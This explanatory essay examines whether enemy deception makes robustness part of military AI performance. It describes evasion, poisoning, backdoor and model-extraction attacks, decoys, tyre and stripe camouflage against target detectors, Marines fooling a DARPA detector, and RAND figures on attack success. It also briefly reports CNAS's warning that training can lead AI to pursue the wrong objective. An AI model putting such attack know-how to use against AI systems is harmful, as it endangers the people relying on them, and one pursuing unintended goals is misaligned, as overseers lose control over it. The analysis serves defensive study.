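# Enemy deception and the case for robustness as part of military AI performance

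## What does it mean for military AI to be brittle or robust?

An AI system is brittle if it tends to fail sharply when conditions differ from those in its training data, and robust if it keeps performing when conditions change. The difference matters especially to armed forces because their opponents change the conditions on purpose. They hide vehicles, jam signals and plant false information, as armies did long before computers existed. Many analysts conclude that military AI must be robust to be effective.

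### What armed forces use AI for

The uses closest to combat are recognising targets, guiding drones, fusing sensor data and advising commanders.

Ukraine uses software trained on 5 million labelled frames of battlefield video, a collection called Avengers Labs, to find tanks, artillery, infantry and aircraft in drone footage. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* that the software processes more than 100,000 video streams a month and detects 70% of enemy targets in real time. The Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works* gives the ministry's figure as 70% of the vehicles and equipment visible in the processed video, at about 2.2 seconds per item. On that reading, a tank hidden well enough not to be visible in the video does not count as a miss.

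AI also steers drones. The Hornet is a loitering munition, a drone that carries a warhead and destroys itself when it strikes. Its optical tracking system can find, follow and attack a target without a pilot. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites an unnamed defence source who said that Ukraine used that many in three months and that most of the strikes used AI guidance.

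Fusing sensor data means combining many feeds into one picture. The main American example, Maven Smart System, puts satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on a single map. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, the US command for the Middle East was drawing on 179 data sources through Maven in 2024, and US forces used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. NATO (2026) announced that its own version reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026.

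Software that advises commanders goes further and proposes what to do. *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense) described a US exercise, DASH-2, in which officers and AI tools planned strikes on a given set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. The officers produced three plans in about 16 minutes. The AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, though not all ten would have worked. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) covered a newer tool that is also promoted for its speed.

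### Why trained models fail in new conditions

Developers train these systems on examples labeled with the right answers, rather than writing down what a tank looks like. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels as often as possible. The model can learn to use any statistical pattern that separates the examples, even one that has nothing to do with tanks.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), a paper on explaining the predictions of AI models, illustrates the problem with a small experiment. The researchers used 20 photographs to train a simple image classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose the photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further images, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position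 or pose.

The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to see whether people would notice. They showed their subjects ten predictions, two of which were wrong because the classifier had mislabeled a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. More than a third of the subjects trusted the classifier at that point, and a little less than half mentioned snow as something it might be using. Trust dropped substantially once the subjects saw which parts of the image had driven the answers. The sample was small, but the problem is general, since eight right answers out of ten look respectable and the score doesn't reveal the rule that produced them.

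The snow rule classifies every training photograph correctly. Suppose that in a new set, half the wolves stand on grass and half the huskies stand in snow. The same rule is now right half the time, which is no better than chance. The link between snow and wolves held in the first set but not in the second, and the training procedure could not distinguish an accidental link from a lasting one.

An experimental US Air Force target-recognition program had a similar problem, with no enemy involved. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an article in the trade publication Defense One, reports the account of Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official. The program first worked with a sensor that searched at a slant for one surface-to-surface missile. When it then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost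 directly overhead, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

The 90% in the headline was the program's confidence in its answers, not an earlier test score. Recognition software commonly attaches a probability to each answer, and this program reported 90% confidence while three answers in four were wrong. An operator who trusted that number would have expected one mistake in ten answers and seen seven or eight. Simpson considered this more worrying than the low accuracy itself, and with reason, since a system that reports low confidence when it is likely to be wrong gives people a chance to step in.

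Simpson blamed the training data, as did Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator. She told Defense One that a model becomes brittle when its training data include too much from one vantage point and too little from others. Driverless car companies can film more streets, but armed forces cannot film Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle they would like, so many developers now fill the gaps with artificial images generated from real ones. The shortage also makes real combat footage valuable. In August 2026 Britain signed an agreement that will give it access to the Avengers Labs data, as Rozouvan (2026) reported in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*.

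The Air Force case is thin evidence because it rests on one general's remarks, which gave a rough percentage and no count of test images. Military Times, which dates the case to 2021, describes the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", but Defense One describes a test. The case does establish that a change of sensor and viewing angle alone can ruin the performance of a system that had looked good.

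### Natural and adversarial robustness

Natural robustness is a model's ability to keep performing through changes that aren't meant to make it fail, such as fog, unfamiliar terrain or a new sensor. Adversarial robustness is its ability to keep performing when an opponent chooses the inputs to make it fail.

Natural robustness is average performance over the conditions that are likely to arise, while adversarial robustness is performance under the worst condition that somebody can bring about. A system can have much more of the first than the second. Imagine a detector that fails at one viewing angle in a hundred. If all angles are equally common, the detector is right 99% of the time, and most buyers would call it reliable. But an opponent, unlike the weather, can search for the bad angle. An opponent who finds it will try to present it every time, and to the extent that this succeeds, accuracy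 falls towards zero.

One machine may need both kinds of robustness. Some Ukrainian drones find their way without satellite navigation, which electronic warfare often degrades or falsifies. As Euromaidan Press explained in *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026), an onboard camera scans roads, rivers and the shape of the land, and software compares them with stored satellite images to work out the drone's position. Heavy snow over the roads would test the system's natural robustness, while smoke that an enemy lays over a landmark would test its adversarial robustness.

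Specialists tend to study attacks on AI separately from failures that arise without an attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is a standard vocabulary for attacks on AI, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It leaves out failures that arise without an attacker, such as plain inaccuracy, so it would not cover the Air Force program's collapse. A system that had withstood every attack it lists might still fail in the same way.

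### Attacks and threat models

An evasion attack makes a trained model answer wrongly by changing its input without changing the model itself. In one well-known case that Vassilev and colleagues mention, altered images led vision software to mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs. Evasion has military precedents in camouflage, which hides real targets, and decoys, which imitate them. Unlike a net or a dummy tank, which has to deceive a human eye, an evasion attack can change the model's answer while leaving the picture looking ordinary to a person.

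A poisoning attack corrupts the data a model learns from or later relies on. Vassilev and colleagues use the term only for attacks at the training stage, when an attacker might insert false examples, alter real ones or tamper with the model directly. In the variant called a backdoor, the attacker plants a particular pattern in the training data and later displays it to trigger an error. The closest older practice is sending false signals. Staff officers who file an enemy's fake radio traffic as genuine will reason from it for weeks after the transmission has ended.

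Model extraction is the theft of information about a model, such as its design or its internal numbers. An attacker may get this information by sending the model many queries and studying the replies. Extraction is not itself a deception, but it helps an enemy prepare one. An enemy with a close copy of the model can test deceptions against it in private and use only the successful ones in battle. Armies have long captured radars and codebooks for much the same purpose.

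How well a system stands up to any of this depends on what the attacker can do. Engineers use a threat model to record their assumptions about what the attacker knows, wants and can change. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by what the attacker knows. They distinguish white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the system, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send queries, and they place gray-box attacks in between. They regard black-box attacks as the most practical and white-box attacks as useful mainly for testing a system against the worst case.

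Saying that a system "is robust" means little without a threat model. For software that looks for vehicles in drone video, a modest threat model would assume that the enemy can repaint and cover its own vehicles, has no access to the software, and wants the vehicles to go unseen. If the enemy then recovers a crashed drone with the model on board, it can still change only its own vehicles, but its knowledge has moved most of the way from black-box to white-box, and a defence that was adequate before may no longer be. If the enemy instead stops hiding and tries to swamp the analysts with false alarms, this is closer to an attack on availability, meaning an attempt to deny users timely and reliable service. A detector with an excellent record of finding hidden vehicles could do badly against it.

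### Safety as a cost and as a complement

Much discussion of AI assumes that safety reduces capability, because every precaution takes money, time or performance, and a competitor who skips it gets ahead. Some military precautions fit that description. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke with Military Times said that it leaves the final strike decision to a human operator, and one said it does so to protect civilians. This rule takes time and requires a working link to the operator, which an enemy can jam. In 2026, the Pentagon treated contractual limits on use as an obstacle. When Anthropic, whose language models powered parts of Maven, refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, according to CSIS.

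Two goods are complementary when more of one raises the value of the other, as safety does here for capability. Brakes, for example, add weight to a car and don't make it faster, but a powerful engine is worth much more in a car that can stop.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could work for a weapon. Suppose a detector finds a share *c* of targets when nobody interferes, and keeps a fraction *r* of that performance when the enemy does. Its performance in battle is then *c* × *r*. If *r* is 0.3, improving *c* from 0.8 to 0.9 raises battlefield performance from 0.24 to 0.27, a gain of three percentage points. If *r* is 0.9, the same improvement raises it from 0.72 to 0.81, a gain of nine points, so better detection helps the force with the more robust system three times as much. Something similar may apply to the fast planners in DASH-2, because the less an officer can rely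 on a plan, the more of the time saved in writing it goes into checking it.

Even when robustness is a complement, hardening a detector might lower *c* while it raises *r*, and the buyer would then have to ask which effect is larger. The formula also leaves out much of what people mean by safety. A weapon that spares civilians, obeys its operators and does not widen a war is safer than one that fails in all three respects, but *c* × *r* can be the same for both.

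## Why would an enemy make robustness part of combat performance?

Enemy soldiers may survive by fooling a target detector, so many analysts count robustness as part of the detector's performance. These analysts do not all mean the same thing by this, and some versions of the claim need far more support than others.

### The premises

*Adversarial Machine Learning: A Threat to NATO Missions* (Alhajjar, 2022), an article for the NATO-accredited Joint Air Power Competence Centre in Germany, argues that researchers did not design machine learning to compete with intelligent opponents, and that a small change to the input can ruin a model's accuracy. Alhajjar, a mathematician at the US Military Academy, adds that in war the enemy will have the time, energy and ability to prepare such changes. A deceived system might mistake friendly vehicles for enemy ones, or an enemy fighter for a bird. So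 machine learning must become more robust before armed forces can make good use of it against opponents who adapt.

The philosopher David Danks wrote in IEEE Spectrum that attacking an AI system takes real work. Someone has to calculate the change to an image or carefully place tape on a stop sign, so civilian developers can hope that nobody will attack their systems in everyday use, but an army cannot. Danks added that armies most want to use machines where soldiers would be in the most danger, which tends to be on ground the enemy controls. AI is therefore most attractive in the places where an enemy can best prepare a deception.

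Laboratory work supports the premise about the technology better than field experience does. *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025), from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, pointed out that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they control the data and can see inside the model. These demonstrations may not show how well the attacks would work in a real operation.

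The consequences are also disputed. Danks noted that these tricks seldom fool people, so an operator who checks the output can often catch a failure before it does harm. But surveillance systems now process more data than people can review. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, held that military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability, only more room for human error and miscalculation. If so, armies can reuse much of what they know about decoys and false signals. Danks thought the deceptions were different, because researchers have made image software mistake a turtle for a rifle, and no ordinary trick would make an intelligence officer do the same. That would mean even an experienced officer may not know what to look for.

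The enemy has a reason to attack in either case, and that reason grows stronger as armies rely more on AI. *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) argued that the spread of AI analysis based on large amounts of data makes corrupting that data a possible military strategy.

### Three readings of the conclusion

On the weak reading, robustness helps in combat, other things being equal, and almost everyone who writes on the subject accepts this. According to an article on The Forge, an Australian defence website, manipulation undermines the advantage that armed forces hope to gain from AI. Foreign Policy (2026) carried a blunter version: "Speed without reliability is worthless." Scharre (2026), of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, approved of the Pentagon's emphasis on speed but added that its processes for checking AI would need to catch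 up. The claim is hard to deny, but it settles little because other things are seldom equal. A defence ministry that accepts it can still decide to spend its money on more drones rather than on robustness.

On the middle reading, a hardened system wins in war even though it scores lower than an unhardened one in ordinary tests. Hoffman (2021), in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, explained the lower score with the example of a classifier that tells wolves from huskies. If a developer trains the classifier to ignore snow, nobody can fool it by adding snow to a picture of a husky. But if wolves appear in snow more often than huskies do, snow is a useful clue, and without it the classifier makes more mistakes on unaltered pictures. Hardening often lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs for this reason, though some methods lower it less than others.

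On the strong reading, an army that pursues combat performance hard enough will end up with AI that is safe overall. Few people say this outright. A former leader of digital transformation at the CIA came close in The Cipher Brief, writing that as critical national security functions come to depend on AI, its safety becomes "inseparable" from the nation's security. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) warned that the United States may put itself at a disadvantage against China by lowering safety and security thresholds to adopt AI faster, because adversaries can exploit the resulting weaknesses.

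Both arguments concern weaknesses that an adversary can exploit, and security against adversaries is only part of safety. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) distinguishes the two. It predicts that the decisive edge will go to whoever can field AI systems they can rely on, which sounds like the strong reading. But it also warns that training alone, without an adversary, can lead a system to pursue the wrong objective, and that greater capability may make this worse. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which the paper quotes, ranked the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite pursue the goals people intended for it. Anyone who fully believed the strong reading would have no need to rank these risks, because competing for performance would address both.

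### The break-even attack rate

A little algebra shows when the middle reading is true. The product *c* × *r*, introduced earlier, describes a battle in which the enemy interferes every time. For a war in which the enemy interferes only sometimes, let *q* be the share of engagements in which it attacks the AI system. Let *A* be the system's clean accuracy, and *R* its accuracy under attack. Its average accuracy over the war is then

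*V* = (1 − *q*)*A* + *qR*

Suppose that hardening lowers *A* by a loss *L* and raises *R* by a gain *G*. The hardened system does better when the gain in the attacked engagements outweighs the loss in the others, that is, when *qG* > (1 − *q*)*L*. The two systems are level at the break-even attack rate:

*q* = *L* / (*L* + *G*)

In an invented example, an unhardened system has *A* = 95 and *R* = 10, and a hardened one has *A* = 88 and *R* = 60. Hardening lowers *A* by 7 points and raises *R* by 50, so the break-even rate is 7/57, or about 12%.

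| Share of engagements under attack | Unhardened system | Hardened system |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0 | 88.0 |
| 5% | 90.8 | 86.6 |
| 12.3% | 84.6 | 84.6 |
| 30% | 69.5 | 79.6 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 60.0 |

An ordinary test, in which nobody attacks, measures only the top row. A buyer who sees only those figures will choose the unhardened system, which is the wrong choice if the enemy attacks in more than about one engagement in eight.

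Some real systems have high clean accuracy but little resistance to attack. Hoffman describes researchers who took apart a commercial antivirus program that was very good at spotting malicious files. They found that its model strongly associated certain sequences of characters with harmless files. When they attached such a sequence to a malicious file, the program classified the file as harmless.

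The break-even rate depends on the ratio of loss to gain. If hardening raised *R* only from 10 to 20, the rate would rise to 41%. Hoffman also warns that hardening a model with artificial attacks that differ from the real ones may leave it more vulnerable to the real ones. In that case *G* is negative, and no attack rate makes the hardened system the better choice. *R* should measure accuracy against the attacks this particular enemy will use, which the buyer has to guess.

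A military can also raise *R* without hardening the model. According to Hoffman, antivirus companies that use machine learning in a limited role generally do not see attacks on their models as a significant threat, because their other tools catch much of what the model misses. A drone operator or a second sensor could similarly catch much of what a target detector misses, without reducing the model's clean accuracy.

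Hoffman uses an example from a talk by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini to show when accuracy should take priority over robustness. One version of a self-driving car crashes once in a million miles under normal conditions, while another crashes once in a hundred thousand miles but is harder to fool. If the developer thinks it unlikely that anyone has both the means and the motive to attack, the more accurate car is the reasonable choice.

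The robust car has nine more ordinary crashes per million miles than the accurate car. Suppose, in the robust car's favor, that an attack always crashes the accurate car and never the robust one. The robust car is then safer overall only if attacks happen more than nine times per million miles, or about once every 111,000 miles. For a car that covers 14,000 miles a year, that is about one attack every eight years. Attacks are far rarer than that on peacetime roads and far more common on a front line.

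A target detector differs from the car in another way, which Hoffman illustrates with malware. When software is built only to spot hostile behaviour, the inputs that nobody has specially disguised are hostile too. An enemy tank with no camouflage against AI is still an enemy tank, so if hardening a detector makes it miss more of these tanks, the loss affects combat as well as the test score.

### An enemy who chooses whether to attack

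Unlike the car's developer, an army cannot treat the attack rate as a given, because its enemy chooses how often to attack, based partly on how well it expects an attack to work.

Suppose the effort of preparing and carrying out an attack is worthwhile to the enemy only if it lowers the system's accuracy by at least 30 points. An attack on the unhardened system lowers its accuracy by 85 points, from 95 to 10, so the enemy attacks every time and the system scores 10. An attack on the hardened system would lower its accuracy by only 28 points, from 88 to 60, so the enemy doesn't attack and the system scores 88.

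The hardened system's accuracy of 60 under attack is the reason for the 88, even though the 60 never shows up in battle. Officers who reviewed the war afterwards would find hardly any attacks on the hardened system and might conclude that the hardening had wasted money.

The result does not depend much on the figure of 30. If the enemy needs a gain of less than 28 points to justify an attack, it attacks both systems, and the hardened one wins by 60 to 10. If it needs between 28 and 85 points, it attacks only the unhardened system, and the hardened one wins by 88 to 10. If it needs more than 85, it attacks neither, and the unhardened system wins by 95 to 88. The seven points of accuracy lost to hardening, which strongly affected the result when the attack rate was fixed, now matter only if the enemy would gain too little from attacking the unhardened system.

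So the resources an attack requires matter a great deal, and they will soon change. The first successful deception may take months of work, but by the hundredth the enemy may need only a tin of paint. Alhajjar and Hoffman both note that an input made to fool one model will often fool another, so the work put into one attack can be reused against other models. But Hoffman thinks that cyber defenders face a harder environment than users of autonomous weapons do, because hackers can probe a network constantly while military engagements are episodic. An enemy with fewer chances to experiment needs more resources for each successful deception.

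The enemy must also know, or guess correctly, how robust the system is. An enemy who underrates the hardened system will attack it anyway and bring it down to 60. An enemy who has never examined the unhardened system may not realise how weak it is, so it may keep performing at 95 for a while. Secrecy can therefore substitute for robustness until the enemy captures a working copy.

An enemy may also save a good trick for the engagements that matter most. Suppose it attacks in only five engagements out of a hundred, but those five matter as much as the other ninety-five together. The attack rate is 5% by count, which makes the unhardened system look better, but 50% when engagements are weighted by importance, and at that rate the hardened system outperforms it by 74 to 52.5. A long period without attacks is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe from them.

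### Heat-seeking missiles and flares

Air forces have been in a similar contest for decades. A heat-seeking missile steers towards the infrared radiation from an aircraft, and a pilot who sees it coming can drop flares, which burn hot and draw it away. Missile designers responded with seekers that distinguish flares from engines, for instance by how suddenly a heat source appears or how quickly it falls behind. In the Falklands War of 1982, about four in five shots with the L model of the American Sidewinder missile hit. Air forces hurried to fit flares, and the M model that followed was better at rejecting them. RAND's *Taking the Measure of AI and National Security* (2023) described this pattern of measure and countermeasure as central to the progress of AI and one of its least appreciated features.

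A 1987 test showed that a weapon can resist its own side's countermeasures and still fail against the enemy's. The AIM-9P, another version of the Sidewinder, was supposed to ignore flares, and it did ignore American flares used by American crews. Then the CIA supplied a flare dispenser from a Soviet Su-25 that had come down in Afghanistan, and mechanics got it working on a MiG-21 within four hours. The missile went for the Soviet flares. The National Interest's *Why America's Mighty Military Doesn't Always Dominate the Battlefield* quotes an interview in which Manclark described the test. He explained that the designers had built the missile to reject American flares, but the Soviet ones differed in burn time, intensity and separation. They were also dirty, and no two looked alike.

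The AIM-9P had a high *R* against the flares available to its designers but a low *R* against the flares it would meet in a war. More testing with American flares would have made the designers more confident without improving the missile. They needed the enemy's equipment, and they got it in peacetime as much by luck as by method. This account relies on one participant's memory, but the mechanism is the one Hoffman describes for machine learning.

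The same thing may have happened again thirty years later, though the evidence is much weaker. In June 2017 a US Navy fighter over Syria fired an AIM-9X, a far more modern Sidewinder, at a Syrian Su-22 from about a mile and a half, and the missile followed the flares. Lawrence (2017), in *Why did the AIM-9X Sidewinder Miss?*, repeated a magazine's speculation that the makers had again calibrated the seeker to American flares, but said he had no idea how plausible this was. It is better established that the American pilot then shot the Su-22 down with a radar-guided missile, which flares do not distract, so a second kind of sensor made up for the failure of the first.

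The comparison supports the weak and middle readings, but not the strong one. Nobody in an air force regards flare rejection as a safety feature that slows missiles down, and a seeker that hits only targets that take no countermeasures would be a poor purchase however well it scored in tests. But an airliner's engines are hot too, and decades of flares have given designers no reason to build a seeker that can tell an airliner from a bomber.

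### Which safety properties an enemy would improve

Flare rejection improved because enemies kept punishing its absence, and because designers could see what had gone wrong and correct it. An enemy will push an army to improve a given safety property of its AI in the same way if four conditions hold:

1. The enemy gains when the property fails.
2. The enemy can cause the failure.
3. The failure hurts the owner's results in combat.
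4. The owner can trace the failure to its source and fix it in time.

A detector's ability to recognise decoys meets all four conditions. The enemy saves its real tanks when the detector fails, the enemy can build the decoys, the detector's owner wastes missiles, and photographs of the wreckage show that the missiles hit decoys.

An enemy has no reason to look for a fault if it would not gain from the failure. If a warning system mistook a military exercise for a nuclear attack, both sides could be destroyed, so a sane enemy would not want to find out what would trigger the mistake.

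The American Patriot air defence system shows what happens when the second condition is missing. According to CNAS, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three allied airmen. Iraq benefited but had not deceived anyone. The argument from enemy deception does not cover this case, yet the army still had a strong reason to care, because according to Foreign Policy it effectively took the Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion. Some failures are so conspicuous and damaging that the owner will notice them even if no enemy exploits them. But these failures happen only by accident, and a rarer fault of the same kind might have gone unnoticed for the whole war.

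The third condition excludes many harms to outsiders. If a detector mistakes a farmer's lorry for an ammunition truck, the detector's owner loses one missile and the battle goes on as before. The enemy might even arrange such a mistake to get photographs of it, but this would hamper the owner's commanders only if outcry at home or abroad began to limit what they could do.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet when the enemy works in secret. Suppose the enemy has planted a backdoor that hides vehicles with a certain marking from a detector, and first uses the marking on the opening day of a war. The army using the detector sees only that it is missing vehicles, and may blame the weather or the operators. By the time engineers find the cause and retrain the model, the army may have lost the battle, and its motive to fix the fault will be of little use. It therefore has to act beforehand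 on what it expects the enemy to do, and not every buyer has that foresight.

These conditions also help sort the cases that Mieke Eoyang, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, raised in Defense One's *Military AI needs guardrails* in 2025. Eoyang argues that armed forces should replace the restrictions built into commercial AI models with military ones, rather than just remove them, because guardrails keep the technology useful. In one case, foreign hackers could use stolen passwords to reach a military AI system and alter its output. This case fits the argument from enemy deception well, provided somebody notices the intrusion.

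Another of Eoyang's cases is a service member on watch over nuclear weapons who, after long exchanges with AI chatbots, has come to suspect that the world is a computer simulation. An army has strong reason to prevent this. But it could happen without an enemy causing it, and it could go on for months without making the army lose an engagement or leaving any trace on its networks.

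## What have enemies done to military AI so far?

Both sides in Ukraine deceive each other constantly, but most of the publicly documented deception fooled people or radar. Attempts to fool a trained model are fewer and more recent, and it is hard to tell whether they worked. This distinction matters because the break-even attack rate counts only attacks on the AI system itself.

### A false radio call

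In January 2025, a command post at Pokrovsk in eastern Ukraine needed to know who held a trench that its men were due to occupy the next day. Édouard Maurin, who was on duty there, knew that Russian troops were listening to the radio, so he pretended to be in the trench and called for help. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers leaving a bunker to check the trench, with an unarmed third person who was apparently a prisoner. Their response showed the command post that the Russians held the position.

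The call that Maurin (2026) describes in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* fooled human listeners, so it is good evidence that a simple lie can move soldiers but no evidence about AI. Maurin goes on to recommend deceiving the whole automated chain that senses, classifies and decides, but he states that he is proposing the effect on automated classifiers and has not observed it. He also founded a company that develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest in the idea.

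AI can also be a tool for deception. In *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (Tucker, 2026), a US special operations leader warns of this danger, which is a different problem from an enemy deceiving AI.

### Decoy drones

Russia mixes unarmed or barely armed decoys into its drone raids on Ukrainian cities. The two main types, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya, carry a lens that reflects radar strongly enough to make them look like armed Shahed drones.

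The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, counted 5,131 long-range drones in December 2025, of which 38% (about 1,950) were decoys. For April 2026 it counted 6,583, the most in any month of the war until then, of which 35% (about 2,300) were decoys. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* puts the share at 35 to 40% in large attacks, while Maurin cites media reports of 50%. The share may rise, since Russia planned to build about 60,000 attack drones and 50,000 decoys during 2026, according to Frontliner.

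Decoys are cheap. Frontliner puts a Gerbera decoy at $2,000 to $3,000 and a Shahed at $50,000 to $70,000. An interceptor missile can cost several hundred thousand dollars, according to CSIS's *Drone Saturation*, and Maurin's range for Western interceptors extends into the millions. A crew that fires a $300,000 missile at a $3,000 decoy spends a hundred times what Russia spent. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* says the decoys are mainly meant to distract and exhaust air defences. It adds that some carry small munitions, so a crew cannot safely ignore a drone even after recognising it as a decoy.

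Ukraine has responded with electronic warfare, which makes the drones less accurate, and with cheaper interceptors. The Sting interceptor drone costs about $2,500. At that price, a crew can shoot at everything and roughly break even on the decoys, which reduces the need to tell them apart from Shaheds.

New America's *The Future of Deception in War* (2025) treats these raids as an old kind of deception that exploits the limits on how much information people can process. The decoys produce a false radar signature and give people too much to deal with at once. A model that sorted radar tracks would face the same decoys, but the published figures do not show that the decoys have fooled such a model.

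### Tyres on bombers

In 2023, Russian crews began laying old tyres on the wings of Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at the Engels air base. Some observers thought the tyres were crude armour against drones. *The War Zone*, a defence news site, suggested Russia wanted to confuse image-matching seekers, which compare what a missile's camera sees with stored images of its target. Around the same time, Ukraine was acquiring cruise missiles with infrared seekers that work this way.

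A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, used the tyres as an example in a public discussion, saying that with tyres on a plane's wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treated this as official confirmation of Russia's purpose. But the quoted remarks describe an effect on models, without citing a test result or a case of a missile missing its target.

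It is also unclear whether the tyres were meant to counter AI. The War Zone's *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires* says they might disrupt scene matching, which lines up the camera's picture with a stored one and needs no trained model, or automated target recognition, which may use such a model. If Russia meant to disrupt scene matching, the tyres were, like flares, a countermeasure to a conventional sensor.

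The tyres did not make the aircraft safe. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled more than 100 small drones into Russia and launched them at air bases in an operation called Spider's Web. The Moscow Times' *We Analyzed New Drone Footage of Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web* (2025) found tyres on the wings of aircraft at the Olenya base, and on one of the two radar planes that drones reached at another base. Janes, a defence intelligence company, analysed satellite radar images that showed four Tu-95 bombers and a transport plane destroyed at Olenya.

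This would be strong evidence that the tyres don't work if AI alone had guided the drones. The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’* describes a combination of autonomous AI and other control. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) mentions reports that Ukraine had used old Russian planes in museums as training data, so that the drones would hit weak spots. Those planes presumably weren't covered in tyres, so a model trained on them might well have struggled with planes that were. But a human pilot could have guided a drone to its target anyway, and nobody outside the operation knows which drones had a pilot.

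### Marines in a cardboard box

The clearest case of people defeating a trained model comes from a friendly test. DARPA was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad in a city, and a squad of Marines provided training data by walking around in front of it for six days. On the seventh day, the Marines had to touch the robot without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. The story comes from Paul Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, as retold in Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*.

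The Marines needed no mathematics or access to the model's code. But if they were the same Marines whose walking had supplied the training data, they had an advantage that an enemy would lack, because they knew exactly what the data contained and so what to avoid. A human sentry would have noticed a somersaulting Marine long before the Marine had covered the 300 metres, so the trick depended on no human keeping watch. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not represent what AI could do even in 2023.

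### Striped trucks

In late May 2026, pictures appeared of Russian military trucks covered in bold white stripes, including on the wheels. Ukraine had been using AI-assisted drones, among them the Hornet, to hunt trucks on roads up to 200 kilometres behind the front. The stripes were fairly clearly meant for the drones' guidance systems. A Russian military blogger, quoted in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), called the paint an attempt to confuse them.

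The paint could plausibly work. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, that it makes a truck look unlike the images in the training data. Humphreys expected any one pattern to work only briefly, because Ukraine could retrain its models on thousands of pictures of painted trucks. Russia could then change the pattern. Some trucks already had a swirling, leaf-like design instead of stripes.

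The outcome therefore depends on how fast each side can react. Moore made the same point about the tyres, noting that if a military needs six months to retrain a model, the enemy may put something else on the wings the next day. Repainting a truck is quick, so Russia has the advantage unless Ukraine can retrain in days or use features that paint does not change. Newdick (2026) points out in *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* that the paint may not affect infrared cameras. Ukraine could also teach drones to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield has them.

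The paint also makes a truck much easier for a person to spot, and Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises a strike. On some drones the AI flags an object, the operator selects it, and the drone then flies itself into the target. Stripes are most likely to help at the first step, because an operator who supervises several drones may never look at a truck that the AI has not flagged. The disguise has failed once the operator has seen and selected the truck.

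Nobody has published detection rates for striped and plain trucks, which would show whether the stripes work. Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, promised in United24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* to keep hitting "these zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as". Kolesnyk has reason to discourage the practice, but a pro-war Russian channel, quoted in Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color* (2026), also doubted that the stripes would affect current drone AI.

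### RAND's feasibility study

Tyres and stripes are guesses about what will confuse a model. Researchers can improve on them by calculating a pattern from the model itself, or from a substitute they have trained. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 RAND study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, examined whether an enemy could use such calculated attacks in a real operation. In its scenario, US forces search for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications. AI sifts the data, people check whatever it flags, and the enemy tries to keep the asset from being flagged. The study left out decoys, as well as attacks that require breaking into a network.

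The researchers first tested how much the attacker needs to know. They trained a small classifier on a standard collection of pictures of everyday things such as cars, dogs and ships. It classified 73% of unaltered pictures correctly. They then attacked it, varying how much the attacker knew.

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the model's internal numbers | 8% |
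| The training data and the model's design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

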